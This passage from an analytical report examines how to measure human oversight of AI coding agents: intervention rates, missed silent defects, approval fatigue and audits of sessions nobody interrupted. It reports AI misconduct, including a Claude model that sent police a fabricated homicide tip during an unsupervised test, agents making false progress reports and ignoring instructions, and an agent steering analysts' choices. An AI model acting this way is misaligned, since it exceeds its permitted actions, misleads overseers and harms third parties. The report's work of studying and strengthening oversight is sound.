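When users repair the agent's work later, *a* falls, because they notice an error but don't intervene in a way the log counts. *d* may fall as well. The developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) valued reviewing the work afterwards, but admitted letting agents work freely with less scrutiny. They found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts, which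 is a reason to let a small error pass.

Trust can lower *a* too, if a user sees a mistake but expects the agent to correct it. Easier tasks lower *e*, and may raise *d* because small changes are easier to check. Agents that ask more questions also lower *e* by clearing up some misunderstandings before they become errors, though the user still has to answer the questions.

An influx of less skilled users can also lower the rate. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that the least fluent users gave no sign of a problem in 85.6% of the failures in their conversations with AI, compared with 22.1% for the most fluent. If each group accounted for half of all failures, users would signal a problem in 46% of them. If the least fluent group's share grew to three quarters, that figure would fall to 30%.

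Chat data also suggest that *d × a*, the share of errors that lead to an intervention, can be small. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Users therefore reacted in about 21% of the conversations with failures, compared with 40% of errors in the worked example. In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of the failure 50% of the time. That figure may be lower still for coding sessions, which usually contain several messages and where broken code often fails visibly. A reader also can't tell from a log whether a silent user missed the failure or noticed it and left.

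### Checks that tell the explanations apart

| Check | Agents err less | Trust is well placed | Users have stopped looking | Users repair later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found later | Fewer | A few more, mostly cheap | More, including costly ones | About as many |
| Review time on complex tasks | Unchanged | Unchanged, but shorter on simple tasks | Shorter | Moves to after the turn |
| Checking when the stakes are high | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Happens later |
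| A new model arrives | Rate drops if the model is better | Checking rises until users know the model | Checking hardly changes | More or fewer repairs |
| A known fault appears | Rate rises | Checking rises once users see the fault | Rate hardly changes | Repairs rise more than interruptions |
| Randomly chosen users get a prompt to review | They find few errors | They find mostly cheap errors | They find many errors, some costly | They intervene sooner |

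The other explanations are easier to check. The company can compare tasks of the same complexity and users with the same experience. If the fall disappears, a change in tasks or users explains it. The company can also report the agent's questions alongside the interventions, to see whether questions replaced interventions.

Errors found later are the most direct evidence of why the rate fell. Suppose that half of all unnoticed errors are found within 60 days. In the example, users would find 5 of these errors per 100 turns before the fall. After it, they would find 2.5 per 100 turns if agents make half as many errors, or 7.5 if users notice half as many. Over 4,000 turns, that is 100 errors or 300. The check is less reliable if users have also stopped looking for old errors.

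To see how the stakes matter, suppose users once opened 80% of the agent's changes to payment code and 20% of its changes to documentation. If the figures are now 80% and 5%, users have probably decided where checking matters. If they are 30% and 5%, users have stopped checking much of the code where a mistake can lose money.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project. Reviewers approved 30.1% in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so easier work is an unlikely explanation. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

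Reviewers also left roughly a fifth fewer comments per review, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of habituation, where people inspect less after repeated good experiences. But reviewers comment largely on problems, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't show which explanation is right because it includes time when nobody was reading the code.

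Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time, and attributed the trend to experience. That is hard to establish, because each reviewer's experience grows as time passes and half of the reviewers supplied 17 or fewer reviews. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of agents' code. Without one, they can't tell from their data whether *e* or *d* fell.

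### When the agent is known to have got worse

If a company knows that its agent got worse on a certain date, attentive users should have intervened more from then on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 |
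| A bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 |

One heavy user's logs cover part of this period. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the developer benvanik (2026) reports 0.9 interruptions per 1,000 tool calls from January 30 to February 12, 5.9 from March 8 to 23, and 11.4 from March 24 to April 1. The share of edits made to files the agent hadn't recently read, a measure that doesn't depend on the user, also worsened, rising from 6.2% in the first of these periods to 33.7% in the second.

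This developer was evidently still watching. But a frustrated user also checks more closely, which raises *d*, so a twelvefold rise in interruptions doesn't mean twelve times as many errors. benvanik was also running more agents at once on more projects. Claude wrote the analysis, at benvanik's request. The interruption rate had already doubled in the period from February 13 to March 7, and most of that period came before the first change Anthropic confirmed.

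Across all users, the decline was harder to see. Anthropic says that at first it struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback and didn't reproduce the problems in its own use and tests. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the overall pattern look inconsistent.

The bug that deleted earlier reasoning would allow a sharper test, because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An analyst with the logs could measure how much the intervention rate rose in those sessions after March 26, then subtract any rise in sessions that were never idle that long. If the difference is small, users may be missing other faults too.

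The episode also shows how trust can go out of date. A user who had good reason in February to stop checking had less reason in March, but would have had to check to find that out.

Instead of waiting for a fault, a company can run randomised experiments that each test one factor. To test the effect of *e*, it can give a random half of users a new model without telling users which model they have. To test the effect of *d*, it can prompt a random half to look at risky edits. If the rate is 6% without the prompt and 9% with it, the prompted users are intervening in three more turns per 100 with the same agent. Someone then has to check whether the extra interventions concern real errors, because false alarms count towards *b*. The experiment suggested earlier, in which only half of the users get checkpoints, tests the effect of *a*.

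### Fewer complaints, but more of them about broken instructions

Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Their linear trend shows a drop of about 12 objections per 100 messages over that period. Better agents are a plausible explanation, since faulty code and wrong diagnoses also accounted for a shrinking share of the objections.

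A change in where people used agents could explain part of the fall. There were 13.2 episodes per 100 messages in code editors but 5.1 in terminals, and terminal sessions were concentrated late in the period. Even if neither rate changed, a complete switch from editors to terminals would lower the combined rate by about 8 episodes per 100 messages, or two thirds of the fall. The researchers also analysed the types of error separately for each setting, but they report the overall trend only for the two combined.

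After a session with an episode, the next session in the same project also had an episode 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. The rate could therefore also fall because projects less prone to episodes were added to the data.

Broken instructions and false progress reports grew as a share of the episodes, but they could still have become less common. If the overall rate fell from 12 to 6 per 100 messages while one type's share rose from 20% to 30%, that type's rate would still fall from 2.4 to 1.8. The share of broken instructions grew within both editors and terminals. The growth in the share of false reports isn't statistically significant within either, so the overall growth may partly reflect the move to terminals, where false reports make up a larger share of complaints.

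Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than following developers' instructions. That would lower *e* for coding errors and leave it higher for broken instructions. But the same pattern would appear if developers were reading less code. Finding a coding error often requires reading or running the code, while a developer can often see at once that the agent ignored an instruction. If *d* fell only for coding errors, developers would complain about them less, and broken instructions would make up a larger share of complaints.

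False progress reports are a particular concern because they can lower *d* for other errors. A developer who reads that all the tests passed has less reason to run them.

### The fall among Anthropic's staff

Anthropic described its employees as "needing to intervene less often" when their interventions per session fell by 39%. Anthropic was attributing the fall to *e*, but the count measures only how often employees intervened. If the count includes ordinary follow-up messages, a drop in those would be a fall in *b*.

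The doubling of success on the hardest tasks is independent evidence only if Claude judged success without relying on how users reacted. Baumann and colleagues, for example, told the model rating their sessions to treat a user moving on to the next task as a sign of satisfaction. If Claude relied on similar evidence, users who stopped noticing errors would have both lowered the intervention count and raised the measured success rate.

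Model release dates could help explain a fall. Anthropic used them to study the longest Claude Code turns, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across releases, and Anthropic argues that better models alone would have caused sharp jumps. A sudden drop in employees' interventions at each release would suggest a fall in *e*. A steady decline would fit growing trust or inattention, but it wouldn't rule out better agents, because the software around the model also improves between releases.

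### Why users keep more code when agents write it all

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users kept 69.9% of the agent's finished lines when the agent wrote almost all the committed code, and 62.6% when human and agent shared the writing. The researchers suggest that the agent's output may have been better, which would mean a lower *e*, or that users may have scrutinized it less, which would mean a lower *d*.

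The rule for sorting sessions explains a little of the gap, because users who rewrite many lines by hand mostly fall outside the vibe-coding group. But it doesn't explain why vibe coders also deleted fewer of the agent's lines without replacing them (26.7%, compared with 31.7%).

The security scan is more informative because it doesn't depend on what users noticed. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in shared commits. Shared commits also include human-written lines, which had fewer weaknesses. If agents wrote half the lines in shared commits, and the human half had the same rate as commits written entirely by humans, the agents' half would have about 0.18 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, still well below 0.47.

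For security weaknesses, better output is therefore a poor explanation of why people intervened less, and less scrutiny is a more likely one. The explanation may differ for other kinds of error. A web page can do exactly what the user wanted and still contain a security weakness, so vibe coders may have kept more code partly because more of it worked.

Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, while interruptions and pushback stayed fairly level. A level intervention rate can also hide an increase in errors. In the worked example, if errors rose from 20 to 25 per 100 turns and users noticed 40% of them instead of 50%, the rate would stay at 10% while unnoticed errors rose from 10 to 15 per 100 turns.

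## Whether people still notice errors when agents usually succeed

In the formula above, *d* is the chance that a user notices an error that matters. That chance may fall as the agent makes fewer errors, because research on older kinds of automation suggests that people watch a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. If the same is true of agents, users intervene less often with a better agent both because it makes fewer errors and because they miss a larger share of them.

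### What older automation predicts

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation that Mitchell and colleagues now apply to agents. A machine that takes over routine work leaves people with the cases it can't handle. But they practise the work less and know less about what the machine is doing, so they are less able to step in when they are most needed.

If a programmer lets an agent write all the login code for six months and then misses a serious error in it, she may have forgotten how such code works. Or she may still know, but have stopped reading the code carefully because it was always fine. Psychologists call this second problem *automation complacency*. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites research going back to the 1990s in which reliable automation led people to monitor it less.

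People also miss rare things when searching is their whole task. In an artificial baggage-screening experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants' miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. This *low-prevalence effect* also affects trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People may get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly, or their minds may wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) identified mind wandering as the main cause in a study of 60 people.

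A similar effect among agent users would distort the intervention rate. Suppose an agent's errors fall from 20 to 2 per 100 turns, while the share that users miss rises from 20% to 80%. Users would catch 16 errors per 100 turns before the change and 0.4 after it, so they would intervene over errors 97.5% less often. Missed errors would fall by only 60%, from 4 to 1.6 per 100 turns. Users would still be better off, but anyone judging by the intervention rate would overestimate the improvement.

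The fourfold figure is only an illustration, because a baggage screener knows what a weapon looks like and a programmer often doesn't know what form an error will take.

### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether programmers notice an agent's errors when nothing points to them. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a *silent defect*, an error not caught by the checks that participants had to run before handing in their work. In the remaining two, the code failed those checks and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

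In one task, the agent had to total each member's gym-style charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

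Few of these failures came from not checking at all:

| What went wrong | Silent defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

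Adding the last 4 to the 28 that participants fixed gives 32 noticed defects out of 71, so *d* was about 45%. The 23 generic checks could mislead anyone who measures supervision from logs, because a user who asks the agent to "check the code" looks attentive in a transcript but may have no idea what could be wrong with it.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't mean that doubling review time would double detection. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, though users who aren't typing haven't necessarily left. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

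More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may have made participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the 11 tasks came from six people. Fading alertness can't fully explain the 9%. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so the rate should have returned to about that level if the effect had worn off. The paper also reports that participants fixed 40% of all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure.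 That implies 14 fixes, but the two groups add up to 13. One more fix in the smaller group would raise its rate from 9% to 18%.

The clearest improvement came after participants saw the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In the second round they targeted their checks better and were more likely to recognize what the results meant, though they were no more likely to do extra checks. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap". Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant received the feedback.

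The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so it did not usually succeed. The research on rare targets suggests that people would catch an even smaller share of silent defects if most of the code were correct. But they might try harder on their own projects, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. The 39% also depends on which defects the researchers chose, since the share fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another.

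### What a 97% approval rate means

Users must answer a permission prompt, but they can do so without reading it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and the 97% quoted earlier comes from its August announcement of the new default. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

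Even the most careful user would approve everything if an agent proposed only sensible actions. If users refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts, they may have caught all of 30 unwanted actions or only half of 60. Hospitals face the same ambiguity when doctors override most alerts.

The rise in approval rates from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became more careless. The agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, and people who disliked prompts could switch to auto mode after March. Now that auto mode is the default, approval rates will cover an even more selective group.

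Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They may read plans more closely than commands. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users can reject one just to improve it.

Anthropic's best evidence of inattention is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who see 50 prompts in a session may differ from those who see fewer.

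These testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. The approval rate also suggests this. If users caught only 13.6% of unwanted actions, 30 correct refusals per 1,000 prompts would mean that about 220 of the prompts were for unwanted actions, which is implausibly many. Real users are probably either more attentive than the testers or mostly refusing actions that are easier to recognize as unwanted. Anthropic used the experiment to support making auto mode the default, and its classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

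People did better at supervising agents on everyday tasks in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In that study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action separately refused about 60% of the 7. The higher detection rate fits the research on rare targets, since bad actions were common here, but the two experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and types of bad action.

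Of the 107 developers who answered the permissions questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. (They could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time, which may be an underestimate because they were reporting on themselves. An interviewee who kept seeing similar requests said, "I stopped caring." Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof of what a user wants.

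But 77% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they could approve nearly all routine prompts without reading them and still catch most dangerous requests. An overall approval rate can't show whether this happens. A company would need to report refusals separately for routine and risky actions, and have someone judge how many approved risky actions were mistakes.

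### Do agents make people worse at supervising them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who delegate their work to an agent get less practice weighing evidence and solving problems, so they lose the skills they need to judge what the agent produces. Newcomers may never develop those skills. Users also lose track of what the agent is doing, and if developers train new models on users' careless approvals, the models may learn to encourage more careless approvals.

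This position paper relies on indirect evidence: older research about automation, developers' accounts of their own declining attention, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes the decline plausible but doesn't measure whether people catch fewer agent errors after months of use.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent carries out a long series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These points show that supervising an agent is harder, but people may still be able to learn it. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught many more silent defects after seeing which of their solutions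 had failed. Ordinary users seldom get such prompt feedback, though, because an error they missed may not cause trouble for months.

Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or create misplaced trust, and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The five cases in which participants misread evidence that was on their screens support this reply.

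A third objection is that better-aligned AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks already rely on oversight. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will help, because people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

Anthropic is more optimistic, and treats the higher interruption rate among its experienced users as a sign that they have moved to active monitoring. This is evidence against the claim that anyone who turns off permission prompts has stopped paying attention, but it doesn't address missed errors, because an interruption shows only that the user noticed something.

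Both sides could be right about different errors. A user may become quicker to stop an agent that is clearly going wrong, and still overlook code that ignores refunds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at catching silent defects, which is some evidence against both the idea that practice improves their instincts and the idea that agents had weakened their judgement. But a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

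Active monitoring also has a limit, because people can follow an agent's lead without noticing anything to object to. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a policy question with an AI coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favor. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

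Neither option was wrong, so the analysts had no error to miss and little reason to interrupt or push back, even though the agent was largely deciding how the analysis went. The trial shows that people can leave much of the judgement to the agent in a session with no interventions. It doesn't show whether they become more deferential with practice.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most direct test would follow the same users for at least six months and occasionally plant a harmless error in the agent's work, a method that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for checking oversight. Users should catch at least as many planted errors at the end as at the start if experienced users monitor actively, and fewer if working with agents makes people worse at supervising them. The errors must be equally difficult in both periods, and some should be silent defects, because a test with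 only visible failures would favor Anthropic's view. A company would need roughly 100 planted errors in each period to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 40%, and more if a few users received most of them.

If detection did fall, the company would need to know whether users had lost skill or only stopped looking, because a well-timed warning can restore attention but only practice can restore skill. To find out, it could tell a random half of them that a particular change contains an error. Users who had only stopped looking should then find the error about as often as they would have six months earlier with the same warning, while those who had lost skill would find it less often. To test whether agents cause the loss of skill, the company could randomly assign some programmers to work without an agent one day a week, then compare how often they and the other programmers find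 the same errors when warned.

Planting errors can also change the behavior being measured. If an agent makes 2 errors per 100 turns and the company plants 2 more, errors become twice as common and users may grow more watchful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes visual-search research that tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. A company that wants to measure ordinary attention should therefore plant few errors, spread them over many users, and wait until the study ends to reveal them, unless leaving an error in place could do harm.

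The log checks described earlier, such as whether people spend longer reviewing complex work, take less effort than planting errors. But a slow review can also be a poor one, as when someone spends ten minutes rerunning the same example.

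## Auditing sessions that nobody interrupted

On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody noticed for more than two months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category for cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic doesn't name the organizations involved, but the police identified their tip site in a statement that appears in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

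The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on random web pages. One page asked for information about a killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had prohibited logins, purchases, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

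The tip went to a spam folder, so no detective followed it up. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on September 28 while reviewing old test transcripts, and told the police on October 7. The review had begun with cybersecurity tests and left the tests that seemed less risky until last.

Nobody was supervising the model during this test, so a log of interventions would have made the session look trouble-free. Someone found the error only by going back to the transcripts. In an audit, people systematically review a sample of sessions in which nobody intervened and estimate how many contain a missed error. Reviewing a smaller sample of the other sessions is also useful, because a user who catches one error can miss another.

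### Deciding what counts as an error

The invented company should define which errors matter before anyone opens a session, or reviewers will adjust the standard to fit what they find. It might count a session as containing such an error if the agent did something that would take at least 30 minutes to fix, exposed private data or couldn't be undone. The definition should include actions that no instruction prohibited, since the false tip broke none of the listed rules.

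The audit also needs a rule for whether an error counts when luck prevented the harm. The false tip had little effect, but only because of a spam filter. It is better to judge an action by the consequences a reasonable person would have expected at the time, and to record the actual harm separately. Otherwise, a change to a spam filter could change the error rate even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

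The AI research lab Transluce used a different standard in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). It rated misbehavior as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were significant, such as unreviewed code reaching customers. Flagrancy matters in a study of an agent's motives, but in an audit of missed errors, an honest mistake that deletes customer data is as bad as a reckless one. Transluce also counted misleading claims even if the agent later corrected them. The audit should leave out those corrected before anyone relied on them.

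### Drawing the sample

The reviewers start by listing every session that had no interruption, pushback, refusal, rollback or recorded takeover, including abandoned sessions. The sessions should be at least 60 days old, so that bugs have had time to surface.

A simple random sample may contain very few of the sessions that could do the most damage. The company can review a larger share of those and then correct for it. Suppose it has 10,000 uninterrupted sessions, and in 1,000 of them the agent changed payment code, touched a live database or sent something outside the company:

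| | Risky sessions | Routine sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reviewed | 150 | 150 |
| Reviewed sessions with an error that mattered | 12 (8%) | 3 (2%) |
| Estimated sessions with such an error | 80 | 180 |

The reviewers found errors in 15 of 300 sessions, or 5%, but this overstates the overall rate because half of the sampled sessions were risky. Each routine session in the sample represents 60 sessions, while each risky one represents fewer than 7. Weighting by these numbers gives an estimate of 260 sessions with errors out of 10,000, or 2.6%. More than two thirds of those 260 are routine, even though a risky session is four times as likely to contain an error.

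The 95% interval is wide, from about 1.4% to 6.0%, because the estimate for routine sessions is based on only three errors. Finding one more would have added 60 sessions to the total. Reviewing 150 risky sessions gives a better estimate for that group but a worse one overall, so a company that mainly wants the overall rate should oversample less. It should never skip the routine group, because the label may be wrong. A reviewer who read only high-risk tests wouldn't have found the false tip.

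### Giving reviewers evidence the user lacked

A reviewer who reads only what the user read is likely to miss the same errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. They also cite research on *anchoring*, which found that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Reviewers should therefore leave the agent's account of its work until last:

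1. Read the user's request and write down what a correct result would have to do.
2. Inspect the final state of the files, the database and any messages the agent sent.
3. Write and run new tests for the requirements from step 1.
4. Search for bug reports, reverts and later repairs to the same code.
5. Read the transcript, to see what the agent told the user and whether the user noticed the error.

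The new tests matter because, as Mitchell and colleagues report, even experienced developers tend to assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests. Those tests may be based on the agent's misunderstanding of the request. A reviewer who has already written "a charge and an equal refund should total zero" is more likely to notice that the code ignores refunds.

In the last step, the reviewer separates missed errors from errors that users dealt with outside the log. If the programmer repaired the code by hand before releasing it, the session contained an unlogged takeover, not a missed error. If the reviewer can't tell which happened, the company should report a range. With 6 unclear sessions in a simple random sample of 300, the range is two percentage points wide before allowing for sampling error.

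A lack of later bug reports is stronger evidence that code works when people use the code often. Thousands of customers may use a payment page within a day, but an error in a tax script that runs once a year can go unnoticed for eleven months.

### If the reviewers find nothing

Suppose that reviewers read a random sample of 300 sessions and find no serious error. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all sessions contain a serious error, and reviewers always recognize one, the chance of finding none in 300 is

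*(1 − p)³⁰⁰*

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. For any sample of *n* sessions with no errors, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, a formula known as the *rule of three*. A clean audit is therefore compatible with as many as 100 serious errors in the company's 10,000 sessions.

Reviewers also miss things. If they catch only 60% of serious errors, 300 sessions are worth as much as 180 perfect reviews:

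*3 ÷ (300 × 0.6) = 1.7%*

The bound is then about 170 sessions out of 10,000. To get it back down to 1%, the company would have to review 500 sessions or find better reviewers.

The bound also assumes that the sessions are independent. If the 300 sessions came from 30 users with ten sessions each, and the correlation between sessions by the same user were 0.05, the variance formula from the section on rates would give a factor of 1.45. The sample would be equivalent to about 207 independent sessions, and the bound would rise from 1% to 1.4%, or to 2.4% with reviewers who catch 60% of errors. The company can't estimate the correlation from a sample without errors, so it has to use an estimate from earlier data or spread the sample over more users.

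### Estimating errors that both reviewers missed

The 60% has to come from somewhere, and one way to estimate it is to have two people review the same sessions separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30 errors, which suggests that B finds 60% of errors in general. If B's 24 errors are 60% of the total, the total is

*30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40*

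Together the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), and they probably both missed about 4 more. This estimate uses *capture–recapture*, the method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. With counts this small, the total could be anywhere from 36 to about 45.

The method assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are hard for anyone to see. The errors on A's list are mostly the easier ones, so B's 60% on that list overstates the share of all errors that B finds. Suppose the sessions also contained 20 security weaknesses that neither reviewer knew how to recognize. The two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60 and the reviewers would have missed 24 errors instead of 4.

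The estimate can also be too high. If A looks mainly for security problems and B mainly for broken pages, their lists will overlap little even if together they find almost every error. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 6 of the errors that only B reported turn out not to be errors, the estimated total falls from 40 to 30. The reviewers should therefore agree on which reports are real, and which describe the same error, before anyone calculates the total.

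Reviewers with similar training probably miss more of the same problems, so the company should treat 40 as a likely minimum unless the reviewers have different specialties. The same applies when the reviewers are two language models, which may have learned from much of the same material.

### Planting known errors

A company can reveal blind spots its reviewers share by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted. It can add 50 errors to copies of old sessions and mix the copies in with the others. If the reviewers catch 20, their estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 54%. If they then found no serious errors in 300 sessions, the upper bound on the share of sessions with such errors would be 2.5% at a detection rate of 40%, or 3.6% at 28%.

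Planting errors in live work is a way to estimate what share of errors users catch. Suppose that users intervene on 20 of 50 planted errors and on 80 real ones in the same period. If real errors are equally hard to notice, there were about 200 of them (80 ÷ 0.4), and about 120 passed without an intervention. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 28% to 54%, so the number of real errors that passed could be anywhere from roughly 70 to 210.

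The main weakness of this method is that it assumes planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If users catch 80 real errors and 40% of the planted ones, the method estimates that there were 200 real errors. But if users actually catch only 20% of real errors, there were 400. The laboratory study of silent defects showed that errors vary a lot in how hard they are to notice. A good source of realistic errors is the company's own record of bugs that surfaced weeks after an agent introduced them. Someone can plant such a bug in similar code, with the kind of confident closing message the agent normally writes. Even these bugs may be too easy to notice, because the record contains only errors that somebody eventually found.

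Planting errors in live work means deceiving people, so users should agree to it beforehand. The company can tell them that some sessions in the next six months may contain a planted error, without saying which, and let them opt out. The warning may make them more watchful, so the measured detection rate will probably be somewhat too high. The company should also promise not to use the results to judge individuals. Customers and other outsiders haven't agreed to the test, so a planted error must never reach them. The Philadelphia police hadn't agreed to Anthropic's test either, and they had to search their records for the tip.

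The company should also plan the clean-up. It should keep a list of the exact lines it changed and set up an automatic check that blocks any release containing them. The agent may have copied the error into another file or written new code that depends on it, so someone should compare the project with a clean copy after the lines are removed. The company should not plant errors in emails, payments or changes to live data, because nobody can reliably reverse them. It must also leave out the 20 interventions over planted errors when it calculates its usual intervention rate.

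### Having a model read the sessions first

A careful review might take half an hour, so 300 sessions would take about 150 hours. No team could review a much larger collection by hand. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute per transcript, a person working without a break would need more than 900 years to do the same search.

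A language model can screen every session and flag suspicious ones for people to read. The mistake is to read only those. Suppose the model flags 500 of the company's 10,000 sessions, and reviewers confirm an error that matters in 160 of them. Reporting 1.6% would treat the other 9,500 sessions as free of errors. If the reviewers also read a random 475 of the unflagged sessions and find errors in 5, those 5 represent about 100 sessions:

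| | Sessions | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 160 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 5 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 975 | 165 | 260 |

The model flagged about 62% of the sessions that contained errors, and the estimated overall error rate is 2.6%, with an interval from about 1.9% to 3.9%. A simple random sample of 975 sessions would have given an interval of about the same width, so the screening hardly improved the estimate. However, it found 165 errors that the company can now repair, compared with about 25 for a random sample.

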